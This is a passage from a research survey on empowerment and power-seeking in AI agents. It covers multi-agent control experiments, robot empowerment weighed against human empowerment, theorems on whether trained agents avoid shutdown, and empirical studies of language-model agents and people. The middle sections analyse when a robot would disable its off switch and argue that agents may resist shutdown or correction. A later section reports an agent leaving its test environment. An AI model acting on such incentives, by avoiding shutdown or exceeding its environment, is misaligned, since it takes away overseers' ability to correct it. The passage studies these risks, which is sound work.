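An agent usually can't tell exactly what others will do, so if their actions affect the outcomes it is trying to control, those actions act as noise in its channel. In the Gaussian formula from earlier, an agent whose actions produce a variance of 15 against a noise variance of 1 has an empowerment of ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. If a second agent's actions add 4 to the noise variance, the first agent's empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 15/5) = 1 bit, and it could recover the lost bit by making the second agent stop.

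The agent could also move away from the second agent or learn to predict what it will do. Belikov suggests that unpredictable neighbours may even be useful, because they could keep an agent from spending all its time with one controllable object. But an agent's empowerment stays high when its neighbours behave regularly or submissively, so it may benefit from making them submissive. Belikov also notes that agents could tacitly agree to keep one object each.

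*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* provides evidence of both conflict and cooperation. In its simplest experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. Each agent maximised its influence over its own pendulum's angle and treated the other's actions as noise. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to rise and stay upright, while the tendon held back the weaker one. This restriction was an unplanned side effect of the stronger agent's pursuit of its own control, because the program chose each agent's action as if the other would do nothing.

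When the motors had similar strength, both pendulums could rise together and both agents had high empowerment. Cooperation can therefore emerge without a shared objective. But each agent generally had less empowerment in this case than a dominant agent did, so a stronger agent in this experiment has no clear reason to prefer cooperating as an equal.

The study's other experiment had no dominant agent, only a flock of 125 simulated agents that tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost most of its influence over its own heading. When each agent maximised its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, which preserved the agents' freedom to turn and kept average empowerment much higher.

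Groups of empowered agents do not always behave this way. In 2019, Charlesworth and Turner studied agents with a similar objective, which was to maximise the number of distinct views they could reach. These agents formed cohesive flocks that moved in one direction. The 2026 study stresses that group behaviour depends on what each agent senses and on how the agents affect one another.

An agent can also maximise someone else's empowerment. When one pendulum maximised the other's, the other could stand upright even with motors too weak to lift it alone. But concentrating help on one agent can leave the helpers with less freedom. In the flock, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction, while the leader moved the opposite way. AI assistants that serve one person can harm bystanders for a related reason.

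These experiments used simple simulated bodies, and the pendulum agents looked only 1.3 seconds ahead. The results show that maximising empowerment can lead to both dominance and cooperation, but not which would be more common among agents that can negotiate, make threats or predict one another's plans.

### A robot's empowerment and a person's

Salge and Polani propose to make robots safer by combining a robot's own empowerment with that of the people around it. They wanted a mathematical counterpart to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which robots must protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. A robot can't easily apply a verbal rule such as "do no harm", because even people disagree about what counts as harm. The proposal uses three channel capacities instead:

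- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to its own sensors and gives it a reason to preserve itself.
- Human empowerment runs from a person's actions to that person's senses. The robot acts to keep this high, which gives it a reason to protect the person and stay out of the way.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it and to respond reliably.

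In one simulation, a laser blocked a person's path but could not harm the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let the person pass. In a dungeon game by Guckelsberger and colleagues, a computer-controlled companion acted on a weighted sum of empowerment measures. When enemies threatened both it and the player, it escaped, rescued the player and then defended itself. When the companion maximised only its own empowerment, it would not follow the player through a narrow corridor, where it had fewer options. Adding transfer empowerment from the companion to the player made it follow.

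Salge and Polani present these measures as secondary to a robot's main job and not as a complete account of ethical behaviour. They also describe a real robot that followed a person while using its own empowerment to keep away from walls and tight passages. A separate program determined whom the robot followed, and empowerment only influenced its route.

The conflict with being switched off appears in Salge and Polani's simulations. One robot shut down automatically when it came too close to a person, so its empowerment fell to zero inside that distance. A robot maximising only its own empowerment would avoid the person. Transfer empowerment was higher in a ring around the person, because the person could stop the robot there by stepping towards it. The robot's own empowerment began to fall in the same area. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable is limited, so if the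 person fully controls the robot's position, the robot cannot control it too.

The balance depends on the weights and on how likely the robot thinks a shutdown is. Suppose a robot can bring about any of eight outcomes, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a person will press its off switch before it acts, its empowerment falls to 1.5 bits, and disabling the switch would restore the other 1.5. Suppose also that the switch gives the person 1 bit of human empowerment, the choice of whether the robot is on, and doesn't otherwise affect the person's options. If the robot adds its own empowerment and the person's with equal weight, it does better by disabling the switch. If it also counts the 1 bit of transfer empowerment that the switch provides, it does better by leaving the switch alone.

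That result does not hold for a more capable robot. With 256 possible outcomes, it has 8 bits of empowerment, and disabling the switch would increase this by 4 bits while still reducing the other quantities by only 2 bits. Weights that make a weak robot accept an off switch can therefore make a stronger one disable it. Leaving the robot's own empowerment out of the sum removes this particular incentive, but it also removes the robot's reason to preserve itself, which the proposal was meant to provide.

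An agent's behaviour also depends on what it expects people to do. The game companion at first avoided the player's line of fire because its model treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting it. Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced this problem by making the companion assume that the player would not kill it. If the robot with 8 bits expects a shutdown only 1% of the time, disabling the switch gains it just 0.08 bits, so it has good reason to leave the switch alone. But when it sees a person reaching for the switch, the expected loss rises to nearly 8 bits. Trusting people therefore makes the robot easier to live with in ordinary circumstances, but does little to stop it from disabling the switch when someone decides to turn it off.

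## Would training on many tasks select for empowerment?

Designers usually train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, often many different ones. If control over the future helps with most tasks, this training might produce agents that seek empowerment even though their objective never mentions it. Leaving empowerment out of the objective would then not be enough to prevent an agent from guarding its off switch. Designers who want a well-prepared agent also might not need to include empowerment explicitly.

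Training on many tasks could have two results. One is wide competence, the ability to achieve any of many goals once the agent knows which one to pursue. If the task serves as the skill code z, a competent agent has high effective empowerment, because the state it ends up in depends reliably on the task. The other is preparation, where the agent moves to a state with high potential empowerment before it knows its goal. Task rewards clearly favour competence. Whether they also favour preparation depends on when the agent learns its task and how much a wrong first move reduces its reward.

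### Four rooms and a hub

Suppose an agent stands outside a building with four rooms, only one of which is the right one. On its first move it can enter any room, whose door then locks behind it permanently, or it can step into a hub. From the hub it must enter a room of its choice on the next move. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the right room is worth 1 on the first move and 0.9 on the second. The hub has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of one-step empowerment, and a locked room has 0.

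| When the agent learns which room is right | Most likely room's chance of being right | Return from entering that room at once | Return from going through the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After the first move | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Never | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| After the first move | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

An agent that knows its task from the start goes directly to the right room. Once it has mastered all four tasks, its final position identifies its task exactly, so it has 2 bits of effective empowerment. But it has never visited the hub, the state with the most potential empowerment after the first move, so training has not taught it to prepare for a task it does not yet know.

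If the agent learns its task after the first move, going to the hub raises its chance of success from 25% to 100% and reduces the reward by only a tenth. If it never learns its task, it has to guess either way, and going to the hub only delays the guess. When one room has a 95% chance of being right, the agent does better by going directly to that room, because the hub removes a 5% risk of failure but reduces the reward by 10%.

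The information does not have to arrive every time. If all four rooms are equally likely and the agent has a probability q of learning its task after the first move, the hub returns

0.9 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.25] = 0.225 + 0.675q

This is more than 0.25 when q is above about 4%. A small chance of learning the task in time can therefore justify preparation when delay does little harm.

### Uncertainty without information

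The agent that never learns its task illustrates a general result. Suppose a policy π behaves in the same way whatever the task is. If R is a reward function drawn from the reward prior and R̄ is the average of all the possible reward functions, then

average over R of E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ R̄(sₜ) ]

where E is the average over the paths that the agent might take under π. The two sides are equal because the states that the agent visits do not depend on R, so it makes no difference whether one averages the rewards before or after adding them up. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves a version of this result, adapted from work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. The best policy under an uncertain reward is the best policy for the average reward.

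An agent that never learns its task therefore faces the same problem as an agent with a single known task, whose reward is R̄. In the building, R̄ gives each room a reward of 0.25, and going through the hub only delays it. Under uncertainty, options are valuable only if the agent will find out something that affects which one it should choose. It could learn this from an explicit instruction, but an agent that remembers the rewards it has received may also be able to work out its task from them, and its policy then depends on the task.

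POWER, the average over possible rewards of the best return, assumes that the agent knows its reward when it chooses a policy. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied agents that get this information late. They proved that the value of such an agent's behaviour has two parts: the average reward that it collects while it waits, and its POWER in the state where it learns its task. If the agent has the same probability p of learning its task at each step, its best behaviour while waiting is to maximise

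R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p × average over R of V*(s, R)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here V*(s, R) is again the best return from s under R. An agent that cares only about its tasks will therefore behave as if its designers had added a bonus for being ready. The bonus can be large even when p is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V* can be as high as 100, so with p = 0.05 the second term can reach 5 while the first cannot exceed 0.95. If every state has the same average reward, only readiness matters.

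Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli give the example of a driver without a passenger, who may wait near many likely customers. A restaurant also prepares for a range of orders before its customers arrive. But neither prepares for every possible outcome, and the agent in the building should likewise ignore the hub when one room is right 95% of the time. Even when training selects for preparation, it favors agents that are ready for the training tasks. This coincides with seeking empowerment only if the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the outcomes the agent can control.

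The formula also assumes that the agent cannot affect when it learns its task. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that if it can, seeking POWER may lead it to prevent people from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its present objective.

### What most reward functions favour

A theorem by Turner and colleagues seems to show that agents will keep their options open even without this kind of uncertainty. It concerns "most" reward functions in a special sense. Any reward function can be rearranged so that the same rewards go to different states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, it holds for at least half of the rearrangements, leaving ties aside.

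Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can die by running into a ghost, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two and a fruit does in the other four, so surviving is the best choice in two thirds of cases.

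The option-keeping theorem compares two actions, a and a′, that are available in the same state. It has two conditions:

1. After some relabelling of states, everything the agent could do following a′ is also something it could do following a.
2. No other action in that state leads to any of the states that lie beyond a or a′.

If both conditions hold, then for every reward function and discount factor, a is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as a′ is. The proof pairs each rearrangement that favours a′ with a different one that favours a. A related result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time. If shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, and the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

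Suppose the agent has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a lobby with one room, and the right door leads to a lobby with four. If the agent is patient enough to ignore the short time it spends in the lobby, it should go right whenever the best of the five rooms is on the right, which is true of 80% of the rearrangements.

The theorem does not apply to the building with the hub, because the agent can also enter the rooms directly and the hub delays it. Suppose the hub and the four rooms each give a different reward for every step the agent spends there. Going through the hub replaces one step in the best room with one step in the hub, so it is optimal only if the hub has the highest reward of the five places, as it does in a fifth of the rearrangements. Yet if the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the hub has a POWER of 0.8 and each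 room has 0.5. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which the action that leads to higher POWER is optimal with a probability of only one third, and conclude that seeking POWER can be a detour.

Even in the building with two doors, the theorem is about agents that each know their own reward. Most of them go right because the room they want is there, not because they value having a choice of rooms. Suppose instead that a single agent trains on five tasks, each rewarding a different room. If it knows its task from the start, it learns to go left for one task and right for the other four. If it never learns its task, both doors give it the same average return. It has a reason to prefer the right door on every task only if it learns its task in the lobby, after choosing a door. In that case the right door gives it an 80% chance of success and the left door 20%. The number of reward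 functions that favor an option is therefore poor evidence about how one agent will behave after training on the full set.

### Objections to counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues extrapolated from their results and conjectured that optimal agents with a discount factor close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that most intelligent agents will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and power, because these are useful for almost any final goal.

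Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Predictions of catastrophe also require that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the theorem mainly supports a different claim, that an agent already pursuing such a goal would resist being shut down. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

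These points weaken the argument that trained agents would cause a catastrophe more than the argument that they would keep their options open in ordinary ways. An agent can wait in a hub without harming anyone. Whether a trained agent would accept harmful ways of gaining options depends on what else its training rewarded or penalised, which the theorem does not cover.

Thorstad challenges the counting itself with what he calls the Dreamland Problem. Designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave but can move between freely, going from any state directly to any other. Each state is a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could accept this as a prediction about real agents, but then designers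 could make dangerous agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and we can't expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is only one state.

The second reply fits agents trained on tasks better, because tasks usually reward particular features of a state. Turner and Tadepalli analyse an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on the items the agent carries, such as keys and swords. Here a rearrangement swaps the values of the items, so a thousand states with the same items give the agent no more options than one such state would. This version of the argument holds despite the Dreamland Problem, but it requires knowing which features the tasks might reward.

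In contrast, an agent that maximised its own empowerment would find Dreamland attractive, just as it would the dial with many useless settings. Training on tasks would not produce this preference unless the tasks rewarded some of Dreamland's states more than others.

Thorstad's most important objection is that the theorem includes no model of how agents acquire their values. An agent whose values favour shutdown acts on those values, not on rearrangements of them, so the rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. For example, Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others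 and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Later work tries to bring the theorem closer to real training. Turner and Tadepalli show that agents don't have to be optimal. They consider any procedure whose decisions depend on some setting θ, such as the reward function used in training. They call the procedure retargetable if every setting that leads to an outcome in set A has n rearrangements that lead to an outcome in set B instead, and these rearrangements are all different. They prove that at least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

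Some agents that learn by trial and error meet this condition, but an agent that always makes the same choice does not. Capability also matters. The learning algorithm DQN could not learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the values of the items would not have made it leave. An algorithm that explores more of the game can respond to such a change. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and produce stronger tendencies to seek power. But their result is a count of settings, and designers do not choose settings at random, so it does not answer Thorstad's objection about where an agent's values come from.

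In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this objection more directly. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function. The possible goals are all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards in one possible goal gives another possible goal.

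The agent then faces a new choice between shutting down and carrying on. If it carries on, there are n states that it could keep returning to. For any goal that makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these n states makes carrying on best, because the agent can then collect the high reward repeatedly instead of only once. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to n goals that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states.

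Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that the result depends on strong assumptions. They assume that training picks one of the possible goals at random, with equal probability, that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Training on many tasks makes this last assumption less plausible, because such training covers more of the world.

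The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is also doubtful. Krakovna and Kramar cite an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but that goal was based on a simple feature of the training levels. Choosing rewards for unfamiliar states at random would rarely produce anything so orderly. Thorstad likewise expects agents with broad training to make fewer and smaller errors of this kind. Part of his evidence is that the language model GPT-4o, when he asked, rejected the idea of giving people tumours to speed up cancer research, though a model's answer about what it would do is weaker evidence than its behaviour.

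Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. He considers an agent with a randomly generated goal, where no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable. If one choice leaves the agent all the options that another does, plus more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If a choice expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to take it and will accept some risk to do so.

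Real choices seldom have this structure. Moving to the hub gives the agent access to four rooms but prevents it from entering any of them immediately, so neither the hub nor a room offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank all such choices without information about the agent's goals. He expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly treats instrumental convergence as a conditional claim, and concludes that the philosophical criticism changes what experiments need to show but does not remove the safety concern.

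### When training should select for preparation

The building with the hub suggests four conditions under which task rewards alone should lead an agent to seek states with many options.

**The agent learns its goal late.** It has to act before it knows its task, then learn the task in time to act on it. If every training episode begins with an instruction, the agent never has to prepare for an unknown task. It may still pick up a habit that resembles preparation. If it could reach the rooms only through the hub, all four tasks would begin with going to the hub, and the agent might go there even without a task. But this habit would give it no reason to visit the hub in a new building where the hub was out of the way.

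**Mistakes are hard to reverse.** If the doors did not lock, an agent in the wrong room could go back to the hub and enter the right room for a return of 0.81. An agent that guessed a room before learning its task would then earn 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.86 on average. Going to the hub first would still earn 0.9, but its advantage over guessing would shrink from 0.65 to 0.04. If the agent could walk from any room to any other in one step, guessing first would earn 0.925 and be the better choice.

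**The tasks are varied.** In the original building, where the agent learns its task after the first move, going to the hub is worthwhile only if no room has more than a 90% chance of being the right one. With a lower discount factor, a delay reduces the value of the reward more, so the tasks have to be more varied to justify the detour. They also have to reward different outcomes, because if a thousand tasks all end in the same room, the agent has no reason to keep the other rooms available.

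**The preparatory step gets credit for later reward.** Going to the hub sacrifices some reward now for more later, so training has to connect the two. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) distinguishes an agent's return within one episode from its return over a lifetime of episodes. If the return counts only the current episode and the next task arrives afterwards, preparing for that task adds nothing to the return. If the designers also reset the world between episodes, preparation has no later effect.

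Research on household robots shows how this condition can be met. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) considers a robot whose changes to a home persist from one task to the next. When the robot has a task, its planner minimises the cost of that task plus the expected cost of the next one. When it has no task, the planner looks for the arrangement of the home that minimises the expected cost of the next task. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) applies the same idea to larger homes. Suppose that moving a chair out of a doorway costs 1, and that leaving it there has a 50% chance of adding 3 to the cost of the next task. Leaving the chair has an expected cost of 1.5, so a robot that counts the next task will move it, while one that counts only the current task will not. The planner's objective includes only task costs and has no term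 for empowerment.

Credit across episodes may not always be necessary. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents with enough memory learned to explore when they met the same problem repeatedly, and they still explored without this credit. But an agent can explore just by varying its actions, whereas preparation often requires a particular step that reduces immediate reward.

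Survival and resources meet the credit condition more easily, because they often help with the current task. Turner describes a possible future in which agents trained on a broad range of tasks come to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because these improved their performance in training, though he calls the details implausibly specific. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, since agents with such goals would behave well as long as they expected their supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Neither argument depends on the agent learning its goal late. An agent that knows its task from the start still has to survive long enough to finish it, so training on many tasks could teach it to protect itself without teaching it to wait in the hub.

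## Evidence from trained agents and from people

If training on many tasks makes learners seek empowered states, agents and people should seek them even when nobody has told them to maximise empowerment. Researchers have estimated the empowerment of language-model agents, children and adults, and two theoretical papers argue that certain ideal agents raise their empowerment without having it as an objective. The direct test would check whether a learner moves to a state with many options before it knows its goal. Most of this work instead measures how well a learner controls its surroundings once it has a goal, or whether learners who achieve more also have higher empowerment.

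### Estimating empowerment from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, studied agents in which a language model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and then reads a description of the result. They measured effective empowerment, here the information that each action carries about a later state:

effective empowerment = average over s of I(A; S₊ | s)

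A is a single action, S₊ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment, and the average is over the states the agent visits.

With a small set of states, one could estimate this by counting how often each action leads to each state. Counting fails with text, because two sentences can describe the same state in different words. The researchers' estimator, EELMA, therefore uses a neural network that converts text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar descriptions. It learns two scores from recorded episodes. One rates how well the current description predicts a later one, and the other does the same with the action included. The difference between the two scores approximates

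log₂ [ p(s₊ | s, a) / p(s₊ | s) ]

and the average difference is the estimate. For example, suppose an agent on a shop's home page later reaches the order list in a quarter of all episodes, but in half of those where it clicks on "Sales". Each time the click is followed by the order list, the difference is 1 bit.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on a grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, where they could also estimate empowerment by counting directly. The two methods ranked states similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When a language model paraphrased the descriptions of the grid, EELMA's typical error was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting. Paraphrasing reduced EELMA's accuracy more in the puzzle, where its average estimate fell to about 0.03 bits although the true value was about 0.30.

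### Empowerment and task success

Song and colleagues hypothesised that agents with higher effective empowerment would do better on average across many goals, and found that they did in both the grid and the puzzle. When they stopped asking the model to reason before it acted, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and rewards fell too. Letting the model see its last three steps raised empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

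The evidence is weaker in more realistic settings. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B in WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. Empowerment correlated with reward at 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four types of website, but each comparison covered only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was 0.39, which would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Simpler measures did worse, such as the variety of pages an agent visited, which had a correlation of 0.16.

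The exceptions show that the estimate does not account for whether an agent's control is useful. On the shopping site, empowerment had no clear relation to reward, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test environment in about 40% of episodes, usually for the real Reddit. Its actions had varied effects, so its empowerment was high, but it did poorly on its tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, small models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. Each command largely determined the message that followed, so the small models scored higher on empowerment than the larger ones.

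The positive results are evidence of competence, because every agent had its goal from the start. Varying the goals also raises the score, because an agent with different goals acts differently in the same state. An agent can therefore get a high score because it can carry out many instructions, even if it does not tend to move to states with many options.

### Logging in

In the grid and the puzzle, moves that changed the state scored higher than moves the rules did not allow. The most interesting high-scoring action came from a version of WebArena's shop-administration site where Song and colleagues had turned off automatic login. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 episodes when it could see its previous step, and in none of 20 episodes when it could not.

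Typing valid credentials averaged 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.09 bits. (True mutual information cannot be negative, but an estimate made by subtracting two imperfect scores can be.) The difference was clearest for passwords. Valid and invalid usernames did not differ significantly, but there were only 22 invalid usernames, and a valid username is of little use with the wrong password.

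Song and colleagues suggest that such scores could help monitors detect an agent gaining access or privileges without a predefined list of dangerous actions. This use is reasonable, but the experiment does not show agents seeking access for its own sake. The agents had to log in to do their tasks, and the standard instructions printed in the paper include the address of the password page. If an agent logged in before it knew whether its task required this, that would be much better evidence of option-seeking.

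### Two theories of implicit empowerment

Wilson and colleagues argue that exploration raises empowerment even when empowerment is not the objective. Their agent follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions that minimise expected free energy. Expected free energy is lower for actions that are expected to lead to preferred observations or reduce the agent's uncertainty.

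In the T-shaped maze described earlier, the agent begins with 1 bit of empowerment. Until it knows which arm holds the cheese, turning left and turning right look the same to it, so its only effective choice is between turning and visiting the cue. Both turns lead into a trap where nothing the agent does changes what it observes, so its empowerment there is 0 bits. After visiting the cue, the agent knows what each turn will bring, so its three actions have three different results and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The agent visits the cue to reduce its uncertainty, and higher empowerment is a side effect.

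This result depends on several assumptions. Wilson and colleagues gave the agent correct beliefs about how the maze works, limited its planning to one step and simplified its observations. In the usual version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position. Every action then has a distinct result from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum and the cue cannot raise it. The result also depends on the agent's preferences, because an agent that prefers to see the same thing repeatedly would go straight into a trap and lose its empowerment.

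The agent also knows its goal from the start and lacks only the location of the cheese. Visiting the cue reveals that location and keeps the agent out of the traps, so the example doesn't show whether the agent is seeking information or keeping its options open. A cue that revealed nothing would distinguish the two, because visiting it would still keep the agent out of the traps.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes a more general claim about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by how plausible it is given past observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces exhaustive planning with learning. It predicts its own actions and gradually improves its policy.

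Hayashi and Takahashi show that a term in their version of Self-AIXI's objective also appears in a formula for what they call variational empowerment. In simplified form,

variational empowerment = I(actions; future) − KL(π* ‖ ζ)

where π* is the optimal policy and ζ is the agent's current one. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the second term shrinks to zero, which raises the total. They conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment as it learns to maximise reward, and that it may therefore seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward that power brings.

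The argument does not establish this, because it shows that the second term shrinks but not that the first one grows. Mohamed and Rezende's lower bound has the same structure, so a better decoder brings it closer to the true value without giving the agent more control. Suppose the optimal policy takes an agent into a locked room where its actions have no effect, so that the first term is zero. If the second term falls from 2 bits to 0 as the agent learns how to behave there, variational empowerment rises from −2 bits to 0, its maximum in that room, even though the agent still controls nothing.

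Hayashi and Takahashi also assume that the agent includes the true environment among those it considers, has unlimited memory and computing power, and can approximate empowerment. They report no experiments.

### People playing without a score

People are a natural comparison because they face many different tasks over their lives. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played a simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no visible score and no objective. The researchers also trained agents for a million steps each, with rewards for novelty, for visiting varied states or for reaching the game's achievements. They did not train any agents to maximise empowerment, because calculating it at that scale would have required too much computation.

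Lidayan and colleagues used each player's record to estimate the one-step empowerment of every state, then added up the estimates. They treated an action's outcome as random if the player had never tried that action in that state, so the total measures the control the player had discovered rather than the control the game made possible.

Adults and children with higher empowerment totals reached more achievements, as did those who visited more varied states. Information gain, which measures how new a player's combinations of state and action were, correlated with achievements in adults but not consistently in children. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), reported no such correlation in either group, so the comparison between the three measures may depend on details of the analysis.

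These findings are only correlations, and several things besides a desire for empowerment could explain them. The empowerment total grows as a player tries actions in more states, so players who explore more tend to have a higher total, whatever their motive. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300. The empowerment and achievement measures also overlap, because the empowerment calculation counts changes in a player's inventory, and many achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, change the inventory.

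The trained agents provide another reason for caution, because they show that a learner can accumulate a lot of empowerment on this measure while pursuing something else. Agents rewarded for novelty ended up with higher empowerment totals than the children, and with totals similar to those of agents rewarded for achievements.

The players may also have had goals of their own. Lidayan and colleagues analysed what some of them said to themselves and classified 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults' as goals, such as needing to get meat or mine something. In an analysis of only ten children, those who stated goals more often also reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.80. A child who collects wood to build a table is pursuing a goal, even if she chose it herself.

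People's behaviour in another game, *Little Alchemy*, matches option-seeking more closely. Players combine elements to create new ones. Brändle and colleagues studied the game in 2023, and Lidayan and colleagues describe the results as showing that adults tried to create elements that increased the number of reactions available to them. An agent maximising potential empowerment would do the same. But so would a player who wants to discover as many elements as possible, so a single goal known from the start could also explain the behaviour.

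### Choosing a machine to keep

The experiments in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* come closest to testing a choice made before the goal is clear. In the first experiment, 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults watched three machines turn stars into stars of various sizes. Each machine had three slots. In one machine, the slot determined the size of the star. Another always produced the same size, and the third produced sizes at random. The participants used the machines for several tasks and then chose one to keep for work, to "make new things". The first column of numbers follows from the definition of empowerment if we count only the choice of slot and the size of the star.

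| Machine | Empowerment | Children who kept it for work | Adults who kept it for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slot determines the size | 1.58 bits | 49% | 75% |
| Always the same size | 0 bits | 31% | 18% |
| Random size | 0 bits | 20% | 7% |

(The paper prints 66.7% for the adults who kept the random machine, but its test statistic fits 6.67%, and the shares could not otherwise add up to 100%.)

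Most adults and about half the children chose the machine with the highest empowerment without knowing what they would have to make next. This is some evidence that people seek options before they have a specific goal. But the participants had just used the machines to make hats of particular sizes and light bulbs of particular brightness, and their preferred machine was the most useful for those tasks. If they expected more tasks like these, Kreps's account of preference for flexibility predicts the same choice. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would need a machine that offered even more control, but only over something useless.

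The participants' choices also depended on what the machine was for. When they chose one to play with, only 31% of children and 59% of adults picked the controllable machine, and the random machine became more popular in both groups. A desire to maximise empowerment cannot explain this change, because a machine's empowerment is the same for work and play. It also cannot explain why more than twice as many adults kept the constant machine for work as the random one, since both have an empowerment of zero.

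A second experiment tested how well 66 children and 60 adults could pursue a known goal. One machine gave control over size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When the goal was to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine, and when it was to make brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the brightness machine. People could evidently tell which feature each machine let them control and use that control when they needed it.

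Even if people seek empowerment, they may not have learned to do so by practising many tasks. The same paper reviews studies of infants as young as three months. In one, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to an infant's foot, and the infant learned to kick to make the mobile move. In others, infants smiled and cooed when their own actions consistently produced an effect, but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did. Infants this young have had little experience of tasks, so evolution may have given them a desire for control. Human behaviour therefore can't show whether an artificial agent would acquire the same desire from task rewards alone.

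### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of the studies here tests whether training on many tasks leads learners to seek empowered states before they know their goal. A suitable experiment would train agents on the same tasks and vary only how early they learn which task they have.

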